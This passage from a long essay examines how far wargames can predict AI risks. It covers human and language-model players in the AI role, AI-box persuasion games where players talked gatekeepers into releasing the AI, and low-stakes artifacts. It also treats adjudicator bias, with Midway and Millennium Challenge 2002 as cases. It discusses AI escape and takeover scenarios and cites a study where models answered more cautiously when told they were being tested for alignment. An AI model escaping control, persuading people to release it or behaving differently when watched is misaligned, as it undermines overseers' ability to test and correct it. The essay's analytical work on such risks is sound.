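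Even if all three premises hold, they show only that an AI could escape, and whether it would try depends on its goals. Adler tried to succeed as an AI with values chosen by dice. Most people assigned to play a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what humans want) will probably scheme throughout the game because the role calls for it. A real misaligned AI might rarely act on its conflicting goals, or might have goals that no player would think of. The number of attempted takeovers in thirty runs is therefore mainly evidence about how people play AIs.

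### Why a failure says less than a success

When the person playing the AI fails, a stronger system might still have succeeded, so a failure is weaker evidence than an escape. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a superhuman AI could escape a particular company's controls. If it could, she expects a human player to escape in 10% of runs, since most of the ways out would be too hard for a person to find. If it could not, she expects an escape in only 1% of runs, because of a careless opponent or a bad ruling. Seeing an escape in one run should raise her estimate from 50% to about 91%, while seeing a failure should lower it only to about 48%.

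One escape would raise her estimate from 50% to 91%, but one failure would lower it only to 48%. Ten failures in a row would lower it to 28% if the runs were independent, but they are not fully independent because every player has human limits. If the only way out is one that no human could find, more runs will not reveal it.

Successes are also much less informative if the adjudicator is generous. Suppose generous rulings alone would let the AI escape in 8% of runs, whether or not a real AI could. The analyst should then expect an escape in about 17% of runs if a real AI could escape and 8% if it could not, so seeing one would raise her estimate of the chance that a real AI could escape to only 68%.

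A failure is stronger evidence when the obstacle would stop any system, however intelligent. For example, no AI can keep running if its only computers have no electricity. Outsiders can check such an obstacle, as with the missing dry docks in the Naval War College's game. They can also check a success if the AI's player writes down the whole plan. Security engineers can then examine each step, and their verdict is better evidence than the plan's success in the game.

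### Persuasion

Persuasion seems to be the ability that a game can test best, because the person playing the AI can actually try to persuade someone. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, played such a game with each of two people who doubted that even a superhuman AI could talk them into releasing it from a sealed computer. Each agreed to chat with him by text for at least two hours while he played the AI. Both let him out, although he had offered to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they didn't.

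This comes closer to meeting the first premise than most AI games, since no adjudicator ruled on whether the persuasion had worked. But Yudkowsky's rules for later games let the AI's player claim almost any other ability. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can say he has supplied one, and both sides treat it as real. The players also agree to keep the conversation secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the winning argument relied on such a claim. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

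He later played three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he writes that he won the first and lost the next two. The stakes had changed, and so had the opponents, who seemed curious rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them. His three wins in five games suggest that a person can talk some people into releasing an AI, at least in a game. The two defeats are very weak evidence of what a superhuman persuader could do.

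Persuasion can also decide much larger games. In one run of the AI Futures Project's game, the AIs won easily, and persuasion gave them a route to power before they were superhuman at persuading people. Everyone important had come to rely on AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between the humans. AIs could also influence people to rewrite the document that set out how the AIs should behave. Afterwards, one participant was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as they are in these games.

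How much that doubt matters depends on how a game settles attempts at persuasion. If the AI's player has to win over the president's player in conversation, one person has actually persuaded another, though the president's player may have had only a few minutes to think and no staff to object. If the facilitator simply rules that the AI's advisers have succeeded, the run shows only what might follow if AIs were that persuasive. Researchers can test that assumption better outside the game, by having a real model try to change people's minds about decisions they care about.

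### How designers make up for the gap

Designers can give the AI's player a list of what the AI can do at each stage. This stops the player from underrating the AI's skills, but it assumes the designers know which abilities will arrive and in what order. A human also still has to decide how to use those abilities. A player told that the AI can find any software flaw may use that ability to rob a bank, when a better strategist would have used it for something else.

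In another approach, the player states an aim and the facilitator decides whether a superintelligence would find a way to achieve it. The player no longer has to invent a superhuman plan, but the facilitator has to estimate the odds of success for a plan that nobody has described. Two experts' estimates could reasonably differ by a factor of a hundred. Rolling dice doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide which rolls count as a success.

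Several people could also share the AI role. They would make fewer careless mistakes than one person and could follow more conversations at once, but intelligence only partly adds up across people. Ten average chess players who confer will blunder less often than one, though they will still miss a move that none of them can see.

Designers can also give the player advantages that stand in for intelligence, such as reading the other teams' private messages or taking back a move after seeing the response. A player who can take back moves will seem to have remarkable foresight, but they can still choose only among moves they thought of. The designers also have to guess how many take-backs would match a given level of ability.

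### Language models in place of human players

Organisers could instead give the role to an actual AI. Language models already take part in some wargames. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a prototype platform that uses them for games about the future of intelligence work. A model can play a human or an AI, and the evidence has different implications for the two uses.

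In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues tested language models as substitutes for people. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams in the same game. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

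The models' discussions were much less humanlike than their decisions. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and instructions to argue more did not help. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices, so simulating a team of hawks would have revealed nothing about how real hawks decide. These models are now long out of date, and Lamparth and colleagues expected the quality of discussion to improve.

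Newer models are still less varied than people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 340 people in a simple game where two companies race to develop AI. In each round, a company can develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. The company ahead at the end wins a large prize, but it may then lose everything, and this is more likely the more often it chose the unsafe option.

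People chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in the first five rounds. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two of them. A thousand runs with one model could therefore miss most of what people do, even if the model's average matched the human average.

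Pham and colleagues also tested whether a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. That result may not hold for larger models, but it is a reason to check that any model can follow the game before interpreting its moves as strategy.

The type of scenario may matter too. Solopova and colleagues found that models agreed with students most in the wildfire simulation and least in the Arctic one, which was about rivalry between states. Most AI games are also about rivalry. However, the wildfire simulation had only one round, and agreement fell in the second round of the others, so agreement may have been higher partly because the simulation was shorter.

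Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects to models as players on more general grounds. She argues that professional wargames are meant to model human decisions, and that a model does not arrive with a grudge against the facilitator or forget things the way a person does. This is a good objection to a model playing the president, but it is much weaker when the model plays an AI, because the organisers then want to see unhuman behaviour.

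### A real model in the AI seat

If a real model plays the AI, nobody has to imagine an AI's goals or reasoning, but the organisers have to know whether the model behaves in a game as it would outside one.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, economic cost, and civilian and military deaths. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for every model.

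The sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' answers. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. The sentence was an unusually blunt cue, and rating a war is much simpler than playing through one. Still, a model that recognises a wargame as a test might behave better in it than in real use.

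Presenting a decision as part of a game can also make models more likely to answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Organisers therefore cannot assume that a game setting always changes a model's caution in the same direction.

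The rules of the game also influence how models behave. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Once the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had found very frequent nuclear use in a different set-up. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation by models to training text full of coercion and deterrence theory. League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives cause it, but they ran each version only a few times and accept that they cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

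More runs would help answer that question, but they cannot remove a bias that the model has in every run. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before, so a thousand runs would only have confirmed that the model repeats history. League and Dawson recommend comparing different models and checking play against something outside the model, such as a mathematically optimal strategy.

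None of this solves the original problem, because today's models are not superhuman strategists either. A model's success in the AI role, like a human's, sets a lower bound on what a superhuman AI could do, but its failure is little evidence about stronger systems. A model's goals are also a poor guide to those of its successors, which will be trained differently. In Pham and colleagues' race, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option in only 17% of early rounds, so organisers who gave it the AI role would have seen a cautious AI. GPT-5.4-nano, a later small model from the same company, chose the unsafe option 54% of the time.

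## Low stakes and behaviour produced by the game itself

The premise that people play as they would act can fail because the stakes are so low. Ordering a cyberattack in a game, for example, harms neither the player nor anyone else. It can also fail because the game gives players reasons to act that real leaders don't have. Wargamers call behaviour a game artifact if the format of the game produced it and nothing in the real situation would.

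### Kinds of artifact

Some players just want to win. In a game about an AI race, the player for Washington might reject a treaty that would make both countries safer because it would leave the US and China tied, which feels like losing. David Banks, who teaches wargaming at King's College London, calls this "gamer mode" in Lux Capital's interview *Why immersion — and not realism — is critical for wargaming*. He finds that even experts in gamer mode are reluctant to rule against their own team.

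Others play to entertain themselves or the table. A bored player running an AI company might leak its best model just to see what happens. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes the effect of boredom in a much simpler task, in which people bet repeatedly on which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on 60% of the time, always betting on red wins the most money, but many people occasionally bet on green. They do so less when researchers raise the payoffs, which suggests that they had been giving up a little money for variety, something wargame players don't have to do.

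Players also exploit rules. Suppose a game gives every research project at least a 10% chance of success, however little a team spends on it. A team could start twenty tiny projects and expect two to succeed. An analyst who didn't know the rule might conclude that AI companies will spread their research across many small projects.

Turns can create pressure to act. Each team in *Intelligence Rising* gets two policy actions per turn, so a government player with no good ideas left may restrict chip exports just to use up the second one.

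Players who know when a game will end can become reckless. Suppose a team that breaks a treaty on AI testing gains 3 points at once but loses 1 point in every later turn because the others retaliate. With five turns still to come, cheating loses the team 2 points overall. On the last turn, cheating gains it the full 3 points because no one has time to retaliate. If treaties tend to collapse in the final half hour of a game, the reason may be that players know it is about to end.

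Finally, players may be cautious because people are watching. A researcher who plays the head of an AI company in front of her colleagues may not want them to remember her as the person who released an unsafe system. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, some players in RAND's nuclear games of the 1950s had the related worry that escalating in the game might encourage escalation in the real world.

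Real leaders feel versions of these pressures. They want to win, they perform for audiences, and the public expects them to act after an attack. A president in the last months of a second term also knows when the job will end. The players' behaviour is an artifact of the game only to the extent that the pressures on them differ from those on real leaders.

### Imagined and real choices

Experiments that compare hypothetical choices with real ones give some idea of how much low stakes matter. In one of the 74 studies that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought it when they had to pay. The gap is usually smaller. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, cites an analysis of 28 studies in which hypothetical payments were typically 1.35 times real ones.

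Most of the studies in Camerer and Hogarth's review compared unpaid participants with participants who earned a little for their choices, or compared low pay with high pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. Average behaviour in bargaining experiments hardly changed either, which is encouraging for games about negotiating an AI treaty. When money did change people's choices, they usually took fewer risks and became less generous. Camerer and Hogarth think people with nothing at stake present themselves as bolder and kinder than they are.

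In a game about an AI race, those two errors could have opposite effects. A player might be too willing to release a barely tested system, which might help explain why no team in *Intelligence Rising* ever delayed its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns. The same player might also be too willing to share the system's benefits with other countries, which would make agreements look easier to reach than they are.

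Moral choices add a further complication. In 2012 Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let people keep money at the price of painful electric shocks to someone else. People were more selfish when they believed the money and the shocks were real than when they only imagined them. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues told people that five mice were about to receive a shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. Of those who believed the mice were in danger, 84% pressed the button, while only 66% of a group who imagined the situation said they would. (No mouse received a shock.)

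People in the mouse experiment were therefore less willing to do a smaller harm to prevent a larger one when they were only imagining it. Likewise, a player might refuse to cut the power to a data centre that hospitals depend on, even to stop a rogue AI, when a real president would do it. Harming mice is very different from harming hospital patients, but the result gives reason to doubt that imagined choices are always more drastic than real ones. An analyst cannot correct for low stakes by assuming that real leaders would be, say, 20% more careful than players in every decision.

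Gneezy argues that real stakes are more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. If so, comparing two versions of a game is more reliable than counting how often players escalate, as it was with student players. But the comparison fails when organisers want to study the effect of the stakes themselves. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people choosing between safer and riskier lotteries became much more cautious when the researchers multiplied the real prizes by 20, 50 and 90, but multiplying imaginary prizes made little difference. Organisers who compared a game about losing a city with one about losing all of humanity might find that players took the same risks in both, even if real leaders would not.

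Offering players a small prize may not make them behave as they would when the stakes are high. Gneezy and colleagues studied the Allais paradox, a set of risky choices in which many people break the standard rules of rational decision-making. Choices about very large imagined sums predicted real high-stakes behaviour better than choices about small real sums did.

High stakes may not make leaders think much better than players do. In Nairobi, Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered people more than a month's pay for avoiding common reasoning errors. People spent about 40% longer on their answers but did little or no better. The stakes of a war are far higher than a month's pay, though, and no ethical experiment can come close to them.

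### Whether players are too aggressive

Rubel thinks that players are more aggressive than real leaders, and Panda and Reddie have a similar, anecdotal impression that wargames overstate the willingness to use nuclear weapons. The archives don't support this as a general rule. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the 26 games that Pauly studied. They did so when American troops faced serious defeat, and they regretted it afterwards.

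The two RAND games of the 1950s show how much players' caution can vary. In one round of the mathematicians' game, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who controlled an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. The social scientists played their version four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison, who wrote a summary of such games for RAND, observed that people who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in print became as cautious as the governments they had criticised when they played.

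Modern games do not always end in restraint. In a series about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, three of the 15 runs ended in general nuclear war (The Republic of Agora, 2024). The designers built the series to find out what creates the most pressure to use nuclear weapons. The games left out ethics and wider politics, which may have removed some of the reasons a real government would have for holding back.

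Whether players launch or hold back in a game does not show what leaders would do. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that does not establish that leaders are more cautious than players. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders have faced ten crises as dangerous as the ones in Pauly's games. If they used nuclear weapons as often as his players did, in 2 cases out of 26, there would be about a 45% chance of getting through all ten without a launch. The record since 1945 is therefore consistent with leaders being as aggressive as the players or much less so.

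The players' own explanations don't settle the question either. According to Ludvik, fear of retaliation came up in twelve games, doubts about the usefulness of nuclear weapons in nine, and reputation in eight. But a player can expect retaliation without fearing it. Pauly's idea of reputation also includes standing among peers, so some players may have been protecting their standing with the senior colleagues in the room. Ludvik considers about a quarter of the classifications debatable. In the game EPSILON 72, for instance, players doubted both that a nuclear conflict would stay limited and that it would achieve anything worthwhile, but Pauly counted only the first doubt.

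Restraint about nuclear weapons also may not extend to the actions that matter most in AI games. Officials have spent decades thinking of a nuclear launch as a catastrophe, whereas many would see hacking a rival's data centre as ordinary statecraft. A player who refuses to launch a nuclear weapon could still order the hack without hesitation, and a real leader might too.

### The case for immersion

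Defenders of wargames reply that a good game makes players forget it is a game. In Banks's account of the argument, a player with relevant expertise who becomes absorbed in the role of a general will make the choices a real general would. He thinks absorption matters more than realistic detail, because a World War II game with 65 pages of rules still has more in common with one with eight pages than with the war.

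Players do become absorbed. About 65% of 77 participants in political-military games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the games there, compared leaving one to waking from a vivid dream. Davison wrote that players in the social scientists' game at RAND felt a "crushing responsibility" and sometimes found it exhausting.

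*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that this feeling explains why players in the social scientists' game never used nuclear weapons. The mathematicians' players saw a hydrogen bomb's effects as table entries, such as a 30% loss of population, and so had less reason to think about the people who would die. This is plausible, but the games differed in many other ways. The mathematicians let players see one another's boards, while the social scientists kept moves secret and put experts on each region in charge. The paper also acknowledges that the mathematicians' players may have been deliberately testing the game's limits. Because there were also few runs, nobody can tell how much of the restraint came from immersion.

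FeldmanHall's experiments are better evidence because they compared imagined choices with behaviour. When her team described the imagined situation in more detail, people's answers moved closer to what people did when they believed the shocks were real. This suggests that a detailed briefing can reduce the error, at least for a short personal decision about money and pain. Evidence from wargames is scarcer. Smith, Ringrose and Barker (2024), in *An experimental intervention to investigate user perceptions*, found little empirical support even for the common belief that board games engage a group better than computer games.

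Players can also be immersed in the wrong thing. Someone who plays Risk for four hours without noticing the time has been immersed in winning, not in the fears of a head of state, so gamer mode is itself a form of immersion. Banks stops play from time to time to remind experts that authentic decisions matter more than victory, but these interruptions may also disrupt the immersion that was supposed to make their decisions authentic.

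Immersion also can't reproduce some pressures on real leaders, such as the risk to their careers and the need to answer to voters.

Fatigue takes time to build up. RAND's fourth game took up almost all of its players' working hours for a month, long enough for some real tiredness to set in. The AI games described earlier last two to four hours, so their players make decisions while fresh. Real officials might have to decide whether to trust an AI's advice in the third week of a crisis, after very little sleep.

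Wargame players also don't fear death, and it is hard to predict how that fear would affect a real leader. It could make her more careful, or lead her to strike before a rival's AI can. It could also make her worse at decisions she would normally get right. Professional basketball players have far more practice at free throws than any president has at handling AI crises, yet Camerer and Hogarth point out that they miss more of them in playoff games than in the regular season.

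### Checks that can expose artifacts

Organisers can test whether players are reckless because the game is about to end by not telling them which turn is the last. In the treaty example, they could roll a die after each turn and stop on a six. There would then always be five more turns to come on average, so cheating would never leave a player better off on average. Players could still guess the end from the time, so the room should be free for longer than the game is likely to need. Thomas Schelling and Bloomfield did not tell players when rounds would end in their Cold War games. If treaties still collapse at about the same stage when nobody knows which turn is the last, the approaching end is probably not the cause.

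Players also need to be free to do nothing. RAND's social scientists let players pass, but the referee could ask them to justify passing and raise reasons to change their minds, which nudges them towards acting. It would be fairer to ask players who act for the same justification. Organisers could also run some games with a fixed number of actions per turn and others with no minimum. If players choose export controls much less often in the second group, players in the first group probably chose many of theirs to fill a turn.

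Asking players why they acted can reveal motives that their moves don't show. Panda and Reddie consider the debrief essential for this reason, and suggest that language models could search transcripts for places where players' stated reasons don't match their decisions. But people are poor at explaining their own choices, and by the debrief they know how the game turned out. A better method is the one in the RAND rules, which allowed players to submit their reasons and expectations with each move. If these notes were private, players might admit that they attacked because they were bored with the game.

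Organisers could also ask how sure each player is that the real decision-maker would do the same. In one study of consumer purchases that Gneezy describes, the share of people who said they would buy something and were "definitely sure" of it was about the same as the share of others who bought it when the purchase was real. It is unknown whether certainty predicts decisions about war equally well, but asking the question takes only a few seconds.

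To test how the desire to win affects decisions, organisers could offer some groups a prize for victory, others a prize for decisions that independent specialists judge realistic, and the rest no prize. The goals written into the roles would have to stay the same, since changing them would change the scenario. If teams released an untested AI in 80% of games with a prize for winning but in 40% with a prize for realism, competition would account for much of the result. The payment rule should be simple, because Gneezy cites an experiment in which explaining a complicated one pushed the rate of false reports above 40%. Equal release rates in all three sets of groups would suggest that competition for a prize is not the cause, but would not rule out an error common to every group, such as taking risks because nobody can die.

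## The influence of designers, sponsors and adjudicators

The people who organise a game have their own motives and usually have more control over the outcome than any player. They can influence it by choosing the question, writing the rules and deciding the effects of the players' actions. They or their sponsors can also press for a conclusion they would welcome.

### Where organisers can influence a result

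The choice of question can favour a result even if everyone is honest during play. According to Appleget, Kline and Burks, American military commands often have time for at most one wargame per plan, which sets the commander's preferred course of action against the enemy's most likely one. A plan can pass that test and still fail against an enemy who does something less likely.

During play, the adjudicator holds the power. In large military games, the adjudicator is often a control team, also called a white cell. Goldblum and Reddie warn that such a team could steer a game towards a result its sponsor wants, for instance to justify keeping a weapons programme. According to the Hoover Institution's guide, organisations have changed rules to influence outcomes and leaked results that helped their cause.

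*The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes the pressure that a game director's bosses, the senior players and the sponsor put on the director. Downes-Martin, who taught at the US Naval War College, once watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative overrule a director and change the design in the middle of a major game. Nobody could then compare play before the change with play after it, and the sponsor lost information it needed. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game while playing it.

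These are only Downes-Martin's recollections, so they don't show how common such interference is, but he also gives a reason to expect it. Research on scientific fraud has found three conditions in nearly all cases: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, their careers were under pressure, and nobody expected to reproduce their experiments exactly. Downes-Martin thinks all three could apply to the people behind any important national security game. At least the last applies to many AI games, since two groups of players rarely produce the same story.

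### Fixed rules and expert judgement

A fixed rule has the same bias every time. If a rule gives any cyberattack on a data centre a 60% chance of success when the true chance is 30%, attacks will succeed twice as often as they should, but anyone can find the figure in the rulebook, dispute it and replay the game with a lower one. An expert who judges each attack separately might be more accurate on average. But she might also, without noticing, give 60% to a plan that fits her view of AI and 30% to an equally good plan that does not.

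Adjudicators can bias even a comparison between two versions of the same game. If a rule exaggerates the success of cyberattacks equally with and without an AI adviser, much of the error may cancel out. But an adjudicator who expects AI advice to cause escalation might interpret ambiguous moves more harshly in the runs that include the adviser, and so create the difference herself. Organisers can reduce this risk by not telling her which version the moves came from.

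Even strict rules usually leave some room for judgement. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a naval wargaming blog, quotes the Royal Navy's rules of 1921, under which a fixed percentage of shots counted as hits. Umpires could still adjust an unrealistic result or reverse a mistake that officers would make only because they were at a table rather than at sea. Such corrections can make a game more accurate, but they also give an umpire who wants a particular result a seemingly legitimate way to get it.

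### The Japanese game before Midway

In early May 1942, Japanese naval officers met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to play out their plan to capture Midway, a Pacific atoll, and destroy the American carriers that came to defend it. In the popular version, as in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz would do a month later, with similar results, but the umpire ruled his moves "impossible" and returned the lost Japanese ships to the game.

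That version seems to combine two stories with different sources. The better-documented one comes from a 1951 book by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, two officers who attended. In the game, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own aircraft were away. Okumiya, as an umpire, threw dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, so that only the *Kaga* sank. The *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the games, which covered New Caledonia and Fiji.

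Ugaki had a good reason to step in. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) notes that in the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs at the carriers and missed with all of them. High-flying bombers could rarely hit a ship that was manoeuvring at speed. In his essay on what wargames can teach, Rubel also defends the ruling as an attempt to stop a lucky throw from deciding the game. The *Akagi* and *Kaga* did sink at Midway, but dive bombers from American carriers sank them, so the game predicted the battle less well than the matching ship names suggest.

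The museum's curator also doubts whether the incident happened as described, because Fuchida was wrong about other events. Fuchida claimed, for instance, to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*. The curator calls him the only eyewitness to have written about the game, but overlooks Fuchida's co-author, Okumiya, who threw the dice. Okumiya was in a good position to know what happened, though he too had reasons after the war to blame Ugaki.

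In the other story, American carriers appeared on the Japanese flank and badly damaged the fleet, and an umpire declared the attack impossible. This would reflect far worse on the organisers, because it is close to what happened in June. Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a study for the US Army's staff college, accepts the story, as do the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully. But *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* traces it to an angry 1946 pamphlet by a former Japanese officer, who repeated it second-hand without naming his source. Fuchida and Okumiya never mention it, although they wanted to show that Ugaki had rigged the games. The story is weak evidence until someone finds a better source.

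Fuchida and Okumiya also claim that rulings on air combat changed, "always in favor of the Japanese forces", which is a more serious charge than the *Kaga*'s return. An umpire can bias a game even if each of his corrections is justified. If each side makes 20 attacks, and each attack has a 5% chance of a freak success, each side will average one freak success. An umpire who cancels only those that hurt his own side gives it an advantage, even though every result he cancels was a fluke.

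But the umpires did not always protect the Japanese fleet. In another game on 25 May, the Americans lost both their carriers, but the Japanese also lost one and had two damaged. There is no record that anyone overturned that result, even though such losses would have upset the plans for the rest of the year.

In a passage from *The Art of Wargaming* quoted in Galarneau's *Japanese Midway Wargame* (1991), Peter Perla thinks the real failure was ignoring the questions raised during the game. Someone asked what the carriers would do if an American carrier force appeared on their flank while they were attacking Midway. The air officer, Genda, replied with a slogan that meant roughly "We'll wipe them out!" Perla's criticism is slightly too harsh, because Admiral Yamamoto then told the carrier commander, Nagumo, to hold back some torpedo-armed aircraft in case an American force did appear. But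 the plan hardly changed, and according to Hanson the carrier force did not follow the order in the battle.

The same navy had accepted a bad result eight months earlier, in a September 1941 game about attacking Pearl Harbor. Captain Ogawa, a former naval attaché in Washington, played the Americans. He disrupted both waves and sank two Japanese carriers, and the planners changed the fleet's route to make it harder to detect. Hanson thinks a string of victories had made the navy unwilling to question its plans by the time of Midway. He bases his analysis on CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), which includes an organisation's culture among the ten elements of a wargame. His explanation is plausible, but two games are too few to rule out others, such as the pressure to act after American bombers raided Japan in April 1942.

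### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined computer simulations with live forces. It tested "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with superior information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a fictional force on the Persian Gulf. In the familiar account, which Hanson repeats, Van Riper sank most of the American fleet on the first day, and the organisers refloated it and restarted the game with tight limits on what he could do.

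The Pentagon released part of Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it. According to the report, Van Riper received an ultimatum from the American side and twice failed to open talks, so he struck first with missiles. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the damage and listed major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The control group ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Some ships put out of action stayed in the game as "fully operational". Van Riper writes that the group worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for the American force to continue.

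The simulation was also biased, because a fault prevented American missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Once the fault was known, the retired officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that the Americans would have lost one fewer ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. He could make this correction because the fault affected all such missiles in the same way. Nobody could correct the control group's figure this way, because it did not come from an estimate of damage.

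Other decisions also favoured the American side:

- Van Riper's forces could not start major attacks at night, because the organisers had too few staff to run a full exercise around the clock.
- The American fleet fired 67 more interceptors against ballistic missiles than it could have had.
- From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and the control group arranged for enemy air defences to expose themselves to American strikes.
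- When the Americans lacked the strength to take four islands, the control group had the defenders of two of them surrender.

The organisers argue that the exercise had other purposes. Live events with real forces had to go ahead on schedule, and the simulated war had to match them. Hanson reports that the organisers also accused Van Riper of exceeding his mandate, and that senior officials denied any undue influence. But the general who commanded the American side defended Van Riper's methods and said they had created an opportunity to learn.

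The need to train real forces was a good reason to restore the fleet. Van Riper himself accepted that the organisers could not let negotiations succeed, since that would have ended the war they wanted to practise. But the need for training does not make the American victory that followed evidence for the concept. Under the exercise directive, the purpose was to "demonstrate and assess" rapid decisive operations. These aims conflict, because a demonstration is meant to succeed and an assessment has to be able to fail. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that the organisers had limited the enemy's freedom in order to produce an American win.

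Van Riper was a party to the dispute and calls his evaluations subjective. But he quotes the control group's messages, which makes his account of the scripting hard to dismiss. His first strike is less reliable as evidence that a real fleet would have sunk. The organisers had skipped the weeks in which the Americans moved into the Gulf, so the ships started the game in confined waters, where they may have been easier to hit. No one replayed the attack to see how much of its success was luck.

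### Who runs the AI games

No published AI game has had a dispute like this, but several give a few people a great deal of influence. Three people helped create *Intelligence Rising* and ran all 43 games in the 2024 paper. The paper is based on their recollections, and they wrote it with a fourth author. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations and accept that the facilitators push the story in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly.

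As a precaution, the fourth author, who had not run any of the games, led the sessions for compiling the findings, and each facilitator wrote down his own answers before seeing the others'. This kept any one of them from dominating the discussion, but it could not make their views independent, because they had been exchanging lessons from their games for years.

Some findings depend on the facilitators much more than others do. Teams very often stole each other's AI models or research secrets, and the players decided whether to attempt a theft, even if they had learned from earlier rulings that theft tends to work. The conclusion that good futures almost always require rivals to coordinate depends more on the facilitators, because it rests on what happened after teams did or did not cooperate. The facilitators decided how safe an advanced AI system was, and they did not all do this in the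 same way. If they believed that racing leaves too little time for safety, games without an agreement would usually end badly whatever else the players did. That belief may well be correct, but games adjudicated by people who hold it do not test it independently.

In the AI Futures Project's game, a facilitator who shares the view of superhuman AI in the group's *AI 2027* forecast will probably let an AI's clever plans succeed more often than a sceptic would. Because the group's views are public, readers at least know which way its rulings are likely to lean, which is harder to tell with a facilitator who has never published a forecast.

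A facilitator's opinions have more influence when time is short. One player of both the AI Futures Project's game and a shorter one with a similar format was frustrated that, in both, the outcomes of creative strategies depended on quick, improvised rulings. A facilitator with thirty seconds to judge an unfamiliar plan will mostly rely on what she already believes. This matters because unfamiliar plans are a large part of the reason for holding a game.

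Public bodies can also have an interest in the conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute helped develop the FlowGPT exercises, which led to a call for governments to have their own staff to evaluate AI models. That is sensible advice, and the officials who played may have reached it without prompting. But the institute itself tests AI models for the UK government, so the recommendation would be more persuasive if a similar exercise designed by a group with no stake in it led to the same conclusion.

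The conflict is sharpest when AI companies rehearse disasters that they might cause, as Axios reported in October 2026. Such a company can sponsor, design and play the game while also being its subject. It has good reason to be honest in private, because a plan based on a flattering game could fail in a real crisis. The temptation to skew the game is greater if the company later shows the results to politicians. A company that opposes a law could design a game in which that law makes the disaster worse, and outsiders would have no way to check.

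### Reducing the influence

The simplest remedy is to have different people design the game, adjudicate it and analyse the results. The designer then can't use rulings to protect a favourite idea, and the analyst has no rulings of her own to defend. This is difficult in a field as small as AI wargaming, where new facilitators often come from the same professional circle. In *Intelligence Rising*, for example, existing facilitators recruit new ones through their own networks.

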